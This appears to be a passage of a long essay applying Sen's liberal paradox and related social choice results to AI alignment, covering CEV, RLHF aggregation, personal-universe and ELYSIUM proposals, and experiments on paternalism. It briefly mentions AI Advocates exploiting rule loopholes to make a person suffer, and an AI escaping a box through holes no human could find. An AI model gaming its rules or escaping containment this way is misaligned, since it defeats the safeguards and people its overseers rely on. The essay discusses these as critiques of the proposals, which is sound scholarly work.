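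This is a sensible response to Arrow. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle by themselves, because the cycle would put a state above itself in every individual's ranking. But Korinek and Balwit also treat rights as a common way for a society to express its partial preferences. Adding Prude's right not to read (c above a) and Lewd's right to read (b above c) to the agreed preference for a over b creates a cycle, so the result is no longer an ordering. Leaving the disputed pairs unranked would have avoided this, but the rights rank them. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by aashishreddy, makes roughly this objection.

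Korinek and Balwit also suggest that near-universal agreement could count, so that the ordering covers more choices. But *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even minimal principles of this kind can conflict with the requirement of no cycles, without any rights being assumed. Suppose humanity is divided into ten equal groups, each ranking ten options from best to worst. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10. The second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last. The third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 at the end, and the other groups continue the pattern. Nine groups in ten then prefer 1 to 2, nine in ten prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to 10, which nine in ten prefer to 1. An AI that treated 90% agreement as decisive would therefore have no best option.

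This may be less of a problem for CEV than for a simple head count. In each of the ten comparisons, the dissenting tenth ranks the winning option last and the losing one first. Yudkowsky wanted strong opposition to reduce coherence, so his AI might not act on any of these majorities. It would then have no instructions about the ten options, rather than contradictory ones.

### Training on human feedback

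Few works apply Sen's theorem directly to AI, and the recent ones seem to use it mostly as an analogy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about methods that rank a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no single ranking is faithful to all of them. The paper compares this with Sen's result by supposing that each model has a "right" to determine the ranking. The comparison is loose because two models that disagree about the same pair of inputs are like two people who are both decisive over the same pair of states, and that conflict doesn't involve the Pareto principle.

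The most direct application of the theorem is still Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kinds of output the raters prefer. The training uses the raters' actual judgements, not idealized ones. Mishra argues that no democratic method of RLHF can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible.

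Mishra's example has two raters, A and B, and three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 says the party's agenda is too complicated for either label. A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra treats the choice between 1 and 3 as a matter of rights and gives it to B, reasoning that A would be content to stay neutral. He also gives B the choice between 2 and 3. The social ranking is then 2, 3, 1, which is B's own ranking and contains no cycle. It also respects the only preference the raters share, which is for 3 over 1. B was therefore given one choice on which the raters already agreed, and A was given no choices to decide.

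The same rankings do produce a cycle if A decides between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. Under Mishra's formal definitions, a right or a unanimous preference rules out the less preferred output. A's right rules out 2, B's right rules out 3, and their shared preference rules out 1, so no output remains.

It's less clear why either rater should have such a right. All three outputs are things one model would tell everybody, and what it tells everybody about a political party is a public matter. *Single-crossing dominance* warns against applying Sen's liberalism to options that don't describe people's personal affairs, and Mishra's outputs don't. In a better version, each state would list what the model tells A in her conversations and what it tells B in his. Suppose each wants blunt answers but cares even more that the other gets neutral ones. This is Ana and Ben's second profile with answers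 in place of paint, and it leads to the same cycle. These preferences are plausible, since plenty of people worry more about what chatbots tell others than about what chatbots tell them.

Sen's theorem can apply to RLHF. Standard RLHF fits one numerical reward to all the raters' comparisons. A ranking by numerical reward can't be cyclic, so standard RLHF must violate one of the theorem's other conditions at some profile. It violates minimal liberalism, because enough other raters can outweigh any single rater on any pair.

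The conclusion that universal alignment is impossible still goes too far. Mishra writes that any AI built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", but the theorem implies only that each rule fails one of the conditions at some profile, and that condition may be the Pareto principle. He gives the example of a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language that she considers racist. A developer could let every student set such limits for her own conversations. According to *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, rights alone never produce a cycle if, roughly, what each person wants for herself doesn't depend on other people's private choices. If that is true of the students, the developer can respect all their limits at once. The developer gives up only the assurance that the students will never end up in a state they all rank below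 another. Many people would accept that risk for a chatbot, although they might hesitate if the stakes were higher.

Mishra also uses Arrow's theorem to conclude that there is no unique voting rule for RLHF. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws a more hopeful lesson from the theorem, which is that developers can keep aggregation democratic by weakening the independence condition. They would still have to address Sen's theorem.

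Sen's theorem needs only two people, so Mishra's advice to build models narrowly aligned with particular groups of users doesn't avoid it. Small groups may even be more vulnerable, because the Pareto principle applies only where everyone agrees, and Korinek and Balwit observe that agreement generally decreases as groups grow. Suppose a third reader joins Sen's example and would rather see Lewd read the book (b) than Prude (a). Then not everyone prefers a to b, and society can rank b first, c second and a last without violating anyone's rights or any shared preference. A narrower model built for Prude and Lewd alone would bring the conflict back.

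## Where one person's sphere ends, and whether separate worlds would secure it

The examples so far concerned matters that clearly belonged to one person, such as Ana's walls and Mira's memory. An AI that guaranteed everyone a sphere would have to decide where each person's sphere ends in matters of diet, religion, family and the body. It would also have to make the spheres compatible with one another, which is difficult even if nobody disputes their boundaries.

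### Matching walls

Gibbard's *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (1974) defined each person's sphere by treating each social state as a list. In the economist Kotaro Suzumura's account, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), one entry records the impersonal features of the world, such as whether the town builds a road. Every other entry records the personal features of one individual, such as the color of her walls. If two states differ only in Ana's entry, the choice between them is hers.

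Sen's minimal liberalism gives two people one protected pair each. Gibbard considered a larger demand, that each person be decisive over every pair that differs only in her own entry. This seems natural, since it would be odd to let Ana choose the color of her walls when Ben's are pink but not when they are white.

Suppose that Ana wants her walls to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from hers. Their rights then settle four comparisons:

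1. When Ben's walls are pink, Ana wants pink, so society ranks "both pink" above "Ana white, Ben pink".
2. When Ana's walls are white, Ben wants pink, so society ranks "Ana white, Ben pink" above "both white".
3. When Ben's walls are white, Ana wants white, so society ranks "both white" above "Ana pink, Ben white".
4. When Ana's walls are pink, Ben wants white, so society ranks "Ana pink, Ben white" above "both pink".

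This is a cycle, and it doesn't depend on the Pareto principle, so a designer who dropped that principle would still face it. It is also not rare. If we ignore ties, two people can rank the four states in 576 combinations, and in 72 of them, or one in eight, one person wants to match and the other wants to differ.

The example seems sillier than it is because it involves walls. Suppose two chess players could each take a treatment that improves memory. One wants it only if her rival has it, because she doesn't want to fall behind. Her rival wants it only if she goes without, because he thinks it's worth the trouble only if it gives him an edge. Each decision concerns the player's own brain, and their preferences have the same form as Ana and Ben's.

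Ana and Ben could each simply choose how to paint. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, who retell the example with shirts, argue that such free choice violates nobody's right and that the problem comes from defining rights by rankings. But as long as an opt-out right means decisiveness, a designer has to limit it somehow.

### Protecting only unconditional preferences

One limit Gibbard considered is to protect Ana's preference for pink only if it is unconditional, meaning that she prefers pink whatever the other entries in the list are. Suzumura proves by contradiction that rights of this kind can't form a cycle. Suppose they did, with each move around the cycle going from a state to one that beats it, and suppose Ana makes some of the moves. Her entry changes only when she moves, and each time it changes to something she likes better whatever the others have. At the end of the cycle her entry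 is back where it started, so she would have to prefer it to itself.

The repair removes the conflict between Ana and Ben by protecting neither of them. Both have conditional preferences, so the AI could paint either house against its owner's wishes. The chess players would lose their protection over their own brains, which is a lot to give up for consistency. Idealization could make this worse, because people who know more about how others' choices will affect them may have more reason to base their own choices on what others choose.

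Which preferences are protected also depends on the exact definition. In a 1978 paper, Suzumura requires the preference to hold across every conceivable state. In a 1980 paper, it only has to hold across the available states. If Ben's walls are white and nobody can repaint them, Ana's wish to match them is a wish for white, and the 1980 version protects it. An AI that controls which states are available could then give Ana her right, or take it away, by deciding whether Ben may repaint.

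Gibbard also proved that rights conflict with the Pareto principle even when they are restricted to unconditional preferences. Ana and Ben's earlier cycle is an example. Of the 144 profiles without ties in which both have an unconditional preference about their own walls, four produce a cycle when the Pareto principle is added. In those four, each wants the neighbor to have the color the neighbor dislikes, and cares more about that than about the color at home. Gibbard's answer to this conflict was to let people waive their rights in some cases.

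### Leaving gaps in the spheres

A designer could instead protect conditional preferences too, but over fewer pairs. The economist Michael Farrell introduced the critical loop, a round trip through different states in which each step is between the two states of someone's protected pair, and the pairs don't all belong to one person. Suzumura calls an assignment of rights coherent if it contains no such loop. Coherence guarantees that every profile has a fully consistent social ranking that respects everyone's protected choices. When an assignment does contain a critical loop, some profile turns that loop into a cycle.

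Sen's assignment of rights in the *Lady Chatterley* case is coherent. Prude's protected pair joins a to c and Lewd's joins c to b, but no protected pair joins b to a. The two men's rights are therefore consistent, and only adding their shared preference for a over b creates a cycle. Ana and Ben's four protected pairs, by contrast, form a square, and removing any one pair makes the assignment coherent. For instance, Ana could always choose her color, while Ben could choose his only when hers is white.

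The gaps grow quickly with the number of people. Ten people with two possible colors each have 1,024 social states and 5,120 pairs of states that differ only in one person's walls. If each protected pair is a link between two states, any set of more than 1,023 links must contain a loop, so a coherent assignment can protect at most about one pair in five. For larger groups the share is roughly two divided by the number of people, or one pair in four billion for eight billion people. One person could keep her whole sphere, but the next could then keep at most half of his, the third a quarter of hers, and so on.

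Most of these pairs describe situations that will never arise, so the fraction exaggerates what people would lose in practice. Still, coherence suits a short list of selected rights better than the promise that everyone runs her own life. Protecting unconditional preferences is the better repair for a promise that broad, because it protects anyone whose faith or diet doesn't depend on what the neighbors do.

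### Changes that affect nobody else

Gibbard's list doesn't explain why the color of Ana's walls belongs in her entry and not among the impersonal features. A familiar answer, usually traced to John Stuart Mill, is that a matter is her own if it doesn't affect anyone else. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) take from Mill's conception of liberty the principle that society should not penalize people after changes in their situation that do not affect others. They prove that every social decision rule that satisfies unanimity and a general version of this principle is dictatorial.

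A numerical example shows how a reasonable rule can break the principle. Suppose society chooses the plan whose worst-off person does better, and the numbers measure how well each person's life goes.

| | Plan x | Plan y | Society chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Ana 10, Ben 2 | Ana 1, Ben 5 | x |
| After Ana's good luck | Ana 11, Ben 2 | Ana 9, Ben 5 | y |
| After Ana's bad luck instead | Ana 3, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 5 | x |

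Ana's good luck doesn't make Ben worse off, and she prefers x both before and after it, yet society responds by switching to y. Under the principle, that is a penalty. Many people would still find the switch fair, since society had chosen x only because y would have been terrible for Ana, and y would no longer be terrible for her.

A weaker principle would forbid penalties only after losses, as in the last row. The rule in the example satisfies it, provided the rule breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off people. The rule also respects unanimity and has no dictator. So an AI could promise Ana that it won't turn against her because of private misfortune. It can't promise this for every private change in her life unless it gives up unanimity or makes one person a dictator.

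It is also unclear what counts as an effect. If Prude lies awake because Lewd is reading, Lewd's reading affects him. Counting such distress would lead back to the "empty box" that Sen objected to, but ignoring it means deciding that some real effects don't matter. Several writers on AI have proposed a technical solution: putting people where nothing they do can reach anybody else.

### A universe for each person

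In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Yampolskiy divides aligning an AI with humanity into extracting each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining values is the hardest part and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He assumes that the AI can learn each person's values, and proposes to avoid combining them by giving every person a simulated universe, which a superintelligence continually adjusts to that person's CEV. The other characters in it could be philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but have no experiences, so their wishes would not need weighing. Two people could share a universe if each accepted one that suited them less well, and he recommends giving them a "divorce" option.

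The proposal makes Gibbard's list easy to draw up, because Ana's entry is whatever happens in Ana's universe. But the base reality that houses the simulated universes lies outside all of them, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that some superintelligence has to run it and divide its resources among them. Suppose it does so fairly and there is plenty for everyone.

"Give everyone what she wants in her own universe" is an aggregation rule, since it takes a profile of preferences and returns a social state, although Yampolskiy says his proposal bypasses the aggregation of values. We can therefore test it against Sen's conditions. Suppose Prude and Lewd live in separate universes, each with a copy of the book, and rank the four possible states as follows.

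| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | neither reads | both read |
| Second | only Prude reads | only Prude reads |
| Third | only Lewd reads | only Lewd reads |
| Worst | both read | neither reads |

Prude would rather not read and Lewd would rather read, whatever happens in the other universe. The rule therefore produces "only Lewd reads", although both men prefer "only Prude reads". Prude's right puts "only Lewd reads" above "both read". Lewd's right puts "both read" above "only Prude reads". Their shared preference puts "only Prude reads" above "only Lewd reads", so the three rankings form a cycle.

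Separate universes prevent people from affecting one another, but they do not change people's preferences about one another, and Sen's proof uses only those preferences. Yampolskiy's rule protects the spheres and violates the Pareto principle. That may well be the right choice, but separate universes do not remove the need to choose between the two conditions.

Yampolskiy almost concedes this when he calls the proposal strictly superior for all possible agents except those who value worse alignment for others. Prude falls under the exception, since he wants Lewd's universe to suit Lewd less well. People with kinder motives can fall under it too. Yampolskiy lets users have universes that are unjust or full of perceived suffering, and a user may even choose to be a slave. If Ben made that choice, Ana might gladly give up her pink walls to spare him, and she too would be wishing for Ben to get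 less of what he asked for.

Abundance could make such preferences more of a problem. If Ana already has nearly everything, one more choice may matter very little to her, so even a mild concern about Ben could outweigh it.

### ELYSIUM and the case of Steve

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, also gives each person a separate utopia. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI called an Advocate represents each person, and people may pool their resources to live together. Baseline rules that apply everywhere forbid using a utopia as a weapon and unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it. An Advocate may create new minds to live in a utopia, but only if they enthusiastically consent to being created.

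In the comments, Thomas Cederborg objected that the rules would not protect an ordinary man called Steve. In his example, another man, Bob, doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, including Steve. Bob's Advocate therefore looks for a way to make Steve suffer within the rules. It designs OldSteve, a person Steve could have become. OldSteve believes that he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and finds the suffering horrific. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies and keep them alive for a long time.

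This is partly a dispute about where Steve's sphere ends. OldSteve lives in Bob's utopia, so he seems to fall within Bob's sphere. But OldSteve is also a person with a life of his own, and Steve thinks OldSteve is Steve. ELYSIUM divides spheres by location, which can't settle a disagreement about identity. Personal universes could raise the same difficulty, because Yampolskiy suggests that software copies of a person from different points in her life could each have a universe, and she might care a great deal about what happened to her other selves.

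Roko replied that the problem arises only if the Advocates are vastly more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg pointed out that his argument had assumed perfect enforcement. Creating OldSteve breaks none of the stated rules, so a stronger enforcer would not prevent it.

The rules could be better if they were not purely human work, and Roko suggested that they might come from an AI-assisted negotiation when ELYSIUM is set up. This partly answers Cederborg's comparison with an AI in a box, which can escape through holes that no human could find. But negotiating what people may do in each other's utopias is another attempt to combine everyone's preferences, which the separate utopias were supposed to make less necessary. Roko expected people to haggle over such rights and admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer.

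He also argued that separation would leave little to police, because isolated people seldom come into conflict and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean. That is true of people now, but such a vendetta takes a lot of effort, and Bob's Advocate would do all the work for him.

Roko's most concrete suggestion was to let anyone stop a computation in another utopia by surrendering as many resources as it uses, with both sets of resources then destroyed. Both sides would lose, so they would have good reason to negotiate. Cederborg replied that some people need very little. If everyone starts with an equal share, ten such people could give up nine shares to shut down nine other people's utopias, and live together on the tenth. Roko answered that the system should ban threats, but these ten people need not threaten anybody. They might simply prefer that the other nine utopias not exist.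 Roko's rule may discourage interference, but it doesn't guarantee anyone's sphere, because others can still destroy it by giving up enough resources.

Cederborg would rather give each person influence over which preferences about her an AI adopts. Roko tried a different way of keeping the Advocates from having such preferences.

### Hiding people from one another

Roko's "cosmic block" would let a person prevent some or all other utopias from knowing about her, except through specified tests, such as one for whether torture is happening there. Bob's Advocate would have no representation of Steve and could not even know he existed. Yampolskiy thinks that users should probably "forget" that they are in a simulation, but his aim is to keep them from coming to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real.

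Hiding people from one another, unlike separating them, does affect preferences. Bob can't single out Steve for punishment if he has never heard of him. But he can still want heretics in general punished, and Cederborg argued that Bob's Advocate would still look for them. Roko accepted part of this point. He suggested that the Advocate might create "OldEve", someone similar but not identical to Steve, and mistreat her with her consent. Prude can likewise object without knowing who the reader is, as long as he thinks somebody may be enjoying the book.

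The block would also require deleting memories, since many people already know each other. Cederborg noted that removing one person from your memory would alter your memories of many others. Two friends who almost stopped speaking after a quarrel about a third person might no longer know why. An AI extrapolating their wishes would have to work from these damaged memories.

A deeper difficulty is that idealization is supposed to give people more knowledge, and a Bob who has forgotten Steve knows less than the actual Bob. His preferences may leave Steve out only because the AI has kept him ignorant. If so, they are not his idealized preferences, since he might have preferences about Steve if he knew of him.

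The AI could first idealize people, with full knowledge, and then hide them from one another. The rankings it works from would still include preferences about other people's utopias, so Sen's cycle could still arise. Bob and Steve might live in a state that both rank below another available one, and neither would find out.

Hiding is also weak security by the standards of republicans such as Pettit, who object to arbitrary power. If Steve is safe only because Bob hasn't heard of him, he loses that safety once Bob learns he exists. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that republicans can't easily escape Sen's paradox by restricting the preferences people may have, and the block looks like a restriction of this kind.

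One version of the block fits idealization better. People who knew everything relevant might decide that they would rather not know how others live. They would then have chosen their ignorance on reflection, rather than having the AI impose it to get convenient preferences out of them. But fully informed people might also decide to keep watch on one another, especially if they learned that some utopias contained a great deal of suffering.

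## Whether idealized people would still want to govern each other's lives

Reflection might remove meddling preferences by giving people more knowledge, whereas hiding people from one another removes them only by keeping people ignorant. If idealized people never had the preferences that create Sen's cycle, the AI would never have to choose between unanimity and personal spheres. How likely this is depends on how much meddling has to disappear and how much of it rests on mistakes.

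### Blau's definition

The mathematician Julian Blau defined meddling exactly in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975). Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, but they allow one comparison. If someone ranks four states w, x, y, z from best to worst, x and y fall between w and z, so her preference for w over z can reasonably be called stronger than her preference for x over y. On Blau's definition, a person meddles if she opposes another person's preference over his own protected pair, and her opposition is stronger in this sense than her preference over her own protected pair.

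In the four-state profile from Sen's proof, both people have meddlesome preferences. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 is decisive over z and w. Person 1 ranks the states w, x, y, z from best to worst, so she opposes his choice of z over w, and her own pair lies between those two states. Person 2 ranks them y, z, w, x, so he opposes her choice of x over y, and his own pair lies between those two. When the protected pairs share a state, the stronger, meddlesome preference need only extend past the person's own pair at one end. Prude, for example, ranks c (nobody reads the book) above a (he reads it) and a above b (Lewd reads it), so his preference for c over b spans his preference for c over a.

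Blau proved that when two people have one protected pair each, and the pairs differ, unanimity and the two rights can conflict only if both people meddle. Shared preferences and person 1's right can't form a cycle by themselves, because she would agree with every step and her own ranking has no cycles. So the cycle must also use person 2's right to put z above w. Person 1 agrees with all the other steps, so she ranks the options w, x, y, z and is a meddler. The same argument applies to person 2. If at most one of them meddles, there is a social ranking without cycles that respects both rights and every shared preference.

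### More than two right-holders

Blau's condition needs to change when there are three right-holders. Let person 1 be decisive over p and q, person 2 over r and s, and person 3 over t and u.

| Person | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | u, p, s, t, q, r |
| 2 | q, r, u, p, s, t |
| 3 | s, t, q, r, u, p |

Suppose three people's rights put p above q, r above s and t above u, respectively. All three people prefer q to r, s to t and u to p, which completes a cycle. Yet nobody meddles in Blau's sense. Person 1, for example, opposes person 2's choice by ranking s above r, but this isn't meddling because only one member of her own pair, p and q, lies between s and r, and meddling requires both.

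Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, use a looser test that does cover this case. On their definition, a decisive person's choice imposes a "strong negative externality" on anyone who ranks the two states in the opposite order with at least one other state in between. They claim that in every cycle each member of society suffers at least one of these. This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose we add to Sen's example a third person who has no protected pair and ranks the states a, c, b. All three people prefer a to b, so the cycle remains, but she disagrees with the two men only about states adjacent in her ranking, so she suffers no strong negative externality. Leaving ties aside, the claim does hold for the people whose rights form part of a cycle, provided the cycle also includes a unanimous preference. Each of them must strongly oppose something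 that another does within his own sphere.

Saari and Petron would therefore let a decisive person choose only when her choice imposes no strong negative externality. They compare this with noise laws, which the authorities enforce only if somebody complains. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* describes Blau's proposed repair, like Gibbard's, as weakening the notion of a right. Saari and Petron's version would weaken it a great deal if a superintelligence applied it. An AI that could bring about billions of states would nearly always find a third state between any two in a person's ranking, so almost every objection would count as strong. Ana, for example, would lose her right to pink walls if a neighbor disliked pink.

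Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people's respect for each other's personal choices. Craven's *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (1982) develops this idea by defining a person as liberal toward another about a personal matter if she adopts his preference on it as her own. If Prude were liberal about Lewd's reading, he would rank b (Lewd reads the book) above c (nobody reads it), because Lewd does. He already ranks c above a (Prude reads it), so he would no longer prefer a to b, and the cycle would disappear. Craven's liberals can still hold firm views. One of them might prefer yellow socks to green and yet be ready to lose two teeth in a fight to protect other people's freedom to choose their socks.

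Craven also found that nobody can always be liberal toward everyone. If one person's choice is between a and b, another's between b and c, and a third's between c and a, their preferences may form a cycle that no single ranking can follow. He accepted that, on his account, people keep their rights only as long as enough others wish to maintain them, and the same would be true of Ana's rights under an AI that relied on idealized people's tolerance.

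### What reflection might do to each motive

People meddle for different reasons, and more knowledge wouldn't affect all of them alike.

Preferences about how other people live are easiest to correct when they rest on factual errors. A man who wants his neighbor's odd diet banned because he thinks it spreads disease will no longer have that reason once he learns that it doesn't. But knowledge can also create such preferences. Someone who never thought about how the family next door lives may learn that one of them is miserable and want to intervene.

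People may give up a spiteful preference once they understand where it comes from. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who opposes green shoes reads a printout of his emotions and sees how much of his campaign comes from bitterness. But this works only on a person who would rather not act out of bitterness. Another man might read the same printout about himself and feel that people who wear green shoes deserve his bitterness.

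Yudkowsky doesn't assume that spite will vanish. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a negotiation procedure proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the negotiators can't agree, the procedure puts a randomly chosen one in charge. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, then even a 99% chance of heaven would not make up for the 1% chance of hell. The spiteful few could therefore demand almost the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky did not reply that extrapolation would remove their spite; he concluded that negotiations must not start from the baseline of a random choice.

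Moral conviction is harder to classify. It differs from ordinary paternalism. *Rejecting Nonpaternalist Motivation*, an experimental study of people who divide income between two workers, distinguishes wanting to impose one's view of fairness on a group from wanting to protect people, against their will, from harm. Some convictions depend on facts. If a man wants to forbid a practice because he believes that God forbids it, learning that there is no God, or that God doesn't mind, might change his view. Other convictions don't seem to depend on anything he could be mistaken about.

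Some people who would still want to govern others' lives may be right to. Arbital argues that vegans and animal-rights activists need not seize control of CEV to have it protect animals, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so strong opposition from a small part of the population should be decisive. This would also mean that a minority decides what others may eat. Reflection could well make that minority larger, and many people would call that progress.

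Concern for another person's good may also grow. Some opponents of commercial surrogacy want to protect women from an arrangement they believe would harm them. Evidence would weaken or strengthen this objection, depending on how the women fare. If idealization makes people kinder, more of them will care about what happens to strangers. In a fully idealized design, everyone knows that idealized Ben has the facts and has thought them through, so nobody needs to protect him from his own ignorance. In the mixed design, his actual choices govern his sphere and may be as ill-informed as ever, so kind and knowledgeable people would have more reason to overrule them.

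People may also care about their standing relative to others. Craven mentions jealousy and hatred as things that could make one person's preferences the opposite of another's. A chess player who wants a memory treatment only if her rival goes without needn't be mistaken about anything, and with more knowledge she might only see how much the advantage is worth. Abundance might weaken her preference more than knowledge would, if rank no longer brought other benefits. The wish to conform is usually a conditional preference about one's own life, so it tends to produce Gibbard's conflict between different people's rights instead of Sen's conflict between rights and the Pareto principle.

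Prude could have nearly any of these motives. If he thinks the book will corrupt Lewd, he may be wrong about Lewd, and reflection may help. But Sen's story doesn't attribute a factual mistake to either man. Prude may know exactly what the book is like and what it will do to Lewd, and simply find it distasteful that anyone would enjoy it. Lewd may know just as well how Prude would feel while reading it. It is reasonable to hope that meddling will fade when it comes from error or some kinds of bitterness, but for the other motives this hope is closer to a guess about human nature.

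### Bob, Dave and the empty set

Cederborg has argued that a single firmly held conviction could be enough to block some designs for an AI. One such design lets an AI do only what makes everyone better off than they would be with no AI. Bob believes that anything as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics. He considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic and strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than with no AI, and if it doesn't, the outcome is worse than no AI in Bob's view. Two people among billions are therefore enough to leave no action that makes everyone better off.

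One reply is that the AI could compensate Bob for not punishing heretics. Imagine nine heretics and one fanatic who values each cake he gets as much as he dislikes each cake that a heretic gets. An AI that can make twenty cakes could give eleven to the fanatic and one to each heretic. The fanatic gains eleven and loses nine, so everyone is better off and nobody is punished. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that many of them would accept such a deal. Cederborg answers that Bob, unlike this fanatic, considers the AI unethical simply because it fails to punish heretics, however many cakes anyone gets.

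The same critic doubted that Bob would keep this view under extrapolation. Heretics go unpunished today, so an AI that left them alone would make nothing worse in that respect. Bob would presumably accept an AI that did nothing if he got some punishment in exchange, so his objection can't be infinitely strong. And once everyone knows the truth about the cosmos, "heretic" may not mean anything. The critic still put the chance that no universal improvement exists at about 20%.

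The point about heresy is strong if Bob's conviction rests on religious doctrine that could turn out to be false. The other points are weaker, because Bob objects to who is in charge as well as to Dave's going unpunished, and no unethical AI is in charge today. Cederborg's best argument is that the problem remains unless extrapolation would change everyone like Bob. If a million people held Bob's view and each had a 99.9% chance of giving it up, about a thousand would keep it.

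This claim is separate from Sen's theorem. The proposal that Bob blocks gives each person a veto over any departure from the world without AI, while the weak Pareto principle gives nobody a veto. Since Bob and Dave disagree about every choice between an AI and no AI, the principle leaves all of those choices open. A Sen cycle needs unanimous preferences, so Bob can prevent one between other people if he doesn't share those preferences. He would paralyze an AI limited to universal improvements, but he could make it easier for a different AI to satisfy both the Pareto principle and Sen's liberalism condition.

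### Experiments on restricting other people's choices

In experiments, actual people readily restrict one another's choices. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), participants called Choice Architects decided which options other participants, the Choosers, could pick from. Each option was a bundle of payments on different dates. Choice Architects often removed the options weighted toward earlier payment, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this benefited the Choosers.

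The Choice Architects acted as if they wanted to align other people's choices with their own aspirations. Concern about temptation doesn't explain their decisions well. A common view in behavioral economics is that people make mistakes when money is available immediately, but the Choice Architects also removed impatient options when all the payments were delayed. They also didn't mainly remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. Their decisions in the laboratory predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

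Idealization may not make people less inclined to meddle. It is meant to bring them closer to what they aspire to be. If they restrict others in the name of those aspirations, making the aspirations clearer and firmer needn't make them more tolerant.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Free to fail?*, Bartling and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 14,000 participants in the United States. Participants could intervene when someone else was about to choose badly because of a mistake about the options. Only a minority took away the other person's freedom to choose, while a large majority were willing to provide information. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) varied how much the Choosers knew. Choice Architects intervened less than half as often when the Choosers were fully informed, although the Architects' own preferences still guided the remaining interventions.

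These two studies fit the idea that people interfere less when they think the other person knows what she is doing. That supports the fully idealized design, in which everyone knows what they are doing, more than the mixed design, which protects choices that people make in ignorance.

None of the experiments can show what idealized people would want. The participants were ordinary people who made quick decisions about strangers, usually over small sums. *Knowledge and Freedom* changed what the Choosers knew, whereas idealization would also change what the interveners know and how long they have thought about it. The experiments also don't measure meddling in Blau's sense, because a Choice Architect gives up nothing of her own when she removes an option from someone else's list. Sen's cycle requires people who would sacrifice a choice within their own sphere to control a choice in another's,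 and such people may be much rarer.

### How often the conflict would arise

Blau thought the conflict was rare. Dougherty and Edward report in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox* that, for two people and four states, he found it in only 4 of the 5,625 possible profiles when ties are allowed. When ties are excluded, the same four produce a conflict out of 576 profiles, or one in 144. Blau conjectured that the share would fall as the number of people grew.

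Dougherty and Edward tested this by simulation and found the opposite. They scattered people and 50 social states at random over a square and had each person prefer the states closer to her. They gave everyone the same number of randomly chosen protected pairs and looked for contradictions in half a million trials.

| People | One protected pair each | Ten protected pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% |
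| 41 | 27.4% | about 100% |
| 60 | 70.3% | about 100% |

The Pareto principle plays a small part in this increase. With three people, about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of states had a unanimous preference, but with 41 people only 3.7 did. Dougherty and Edward point out that most of the conflicts in larger groups came from rights that clashed with each other. This is to be expected when a computer assigns rights over arbitrary pairs of states, which may have nothing to do with the person who holds the right.

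In a more realistic model, each of three people decided only whether to sleep on their back or belly. The rate of contradiction was still 66.6%. But the model made every ranking of the eight states equally likely, so a person's preference between back and belly was as likely as not to flip when a stranger changed position. The simulations also counted contradictions anywhere in the social ranking, even though a cycle among eight bad states would not stop an AI from choosing a ninth that beat them all.

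How often idealized people would be unanimous depends on two opposing factors. Unanimity is very rare in large groups if people form their preferences independently. If each of 1,000 people has a 99% chance of preferring x to y, the chance that all of them do is only about 4 in 100,000. For eight billion people to have an even chance of agreeing, each could have no more than about one chance in 11.5 billion of dissenting. On these figures, a designer who promised to respect strict unanimity would almost never have to act on that promise.

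Idealized people would have the same facts and consider the same arguments, so they would not make up their minds independently. CEV is useful only if this makes them agree about a good deal, and the more they agree, the more often the Pareto principle applies. Convergence is supposed to eliminate meddling preferences, but it would also produce the unanimous preferences that a cycle requires, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

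CEV would act on less than unanimity, which makes the problem worse. Blau's result, and the sound part of Saari and Petron's, depend on right-holders sharing every preference that the Pareto principle enforces. If agreement among 99% of people is enough, Ana needn't share it. When she wants her walls pink and 99% would like them white, her right conflicts with their agreement over a single pair of states. Her lack of any opinion about other people's walls no longer prevents the conflict, and the others needn't feel strongly or give up anything of their own.

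A designer could discount preferences about how other people live instead of waiting for reflection to remove them. A designer who relies on reflection alone needs it to keep more than 1% of people out of the majority on every question that belongs to someone's personal sphere.

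## Limiting the Pareto principle

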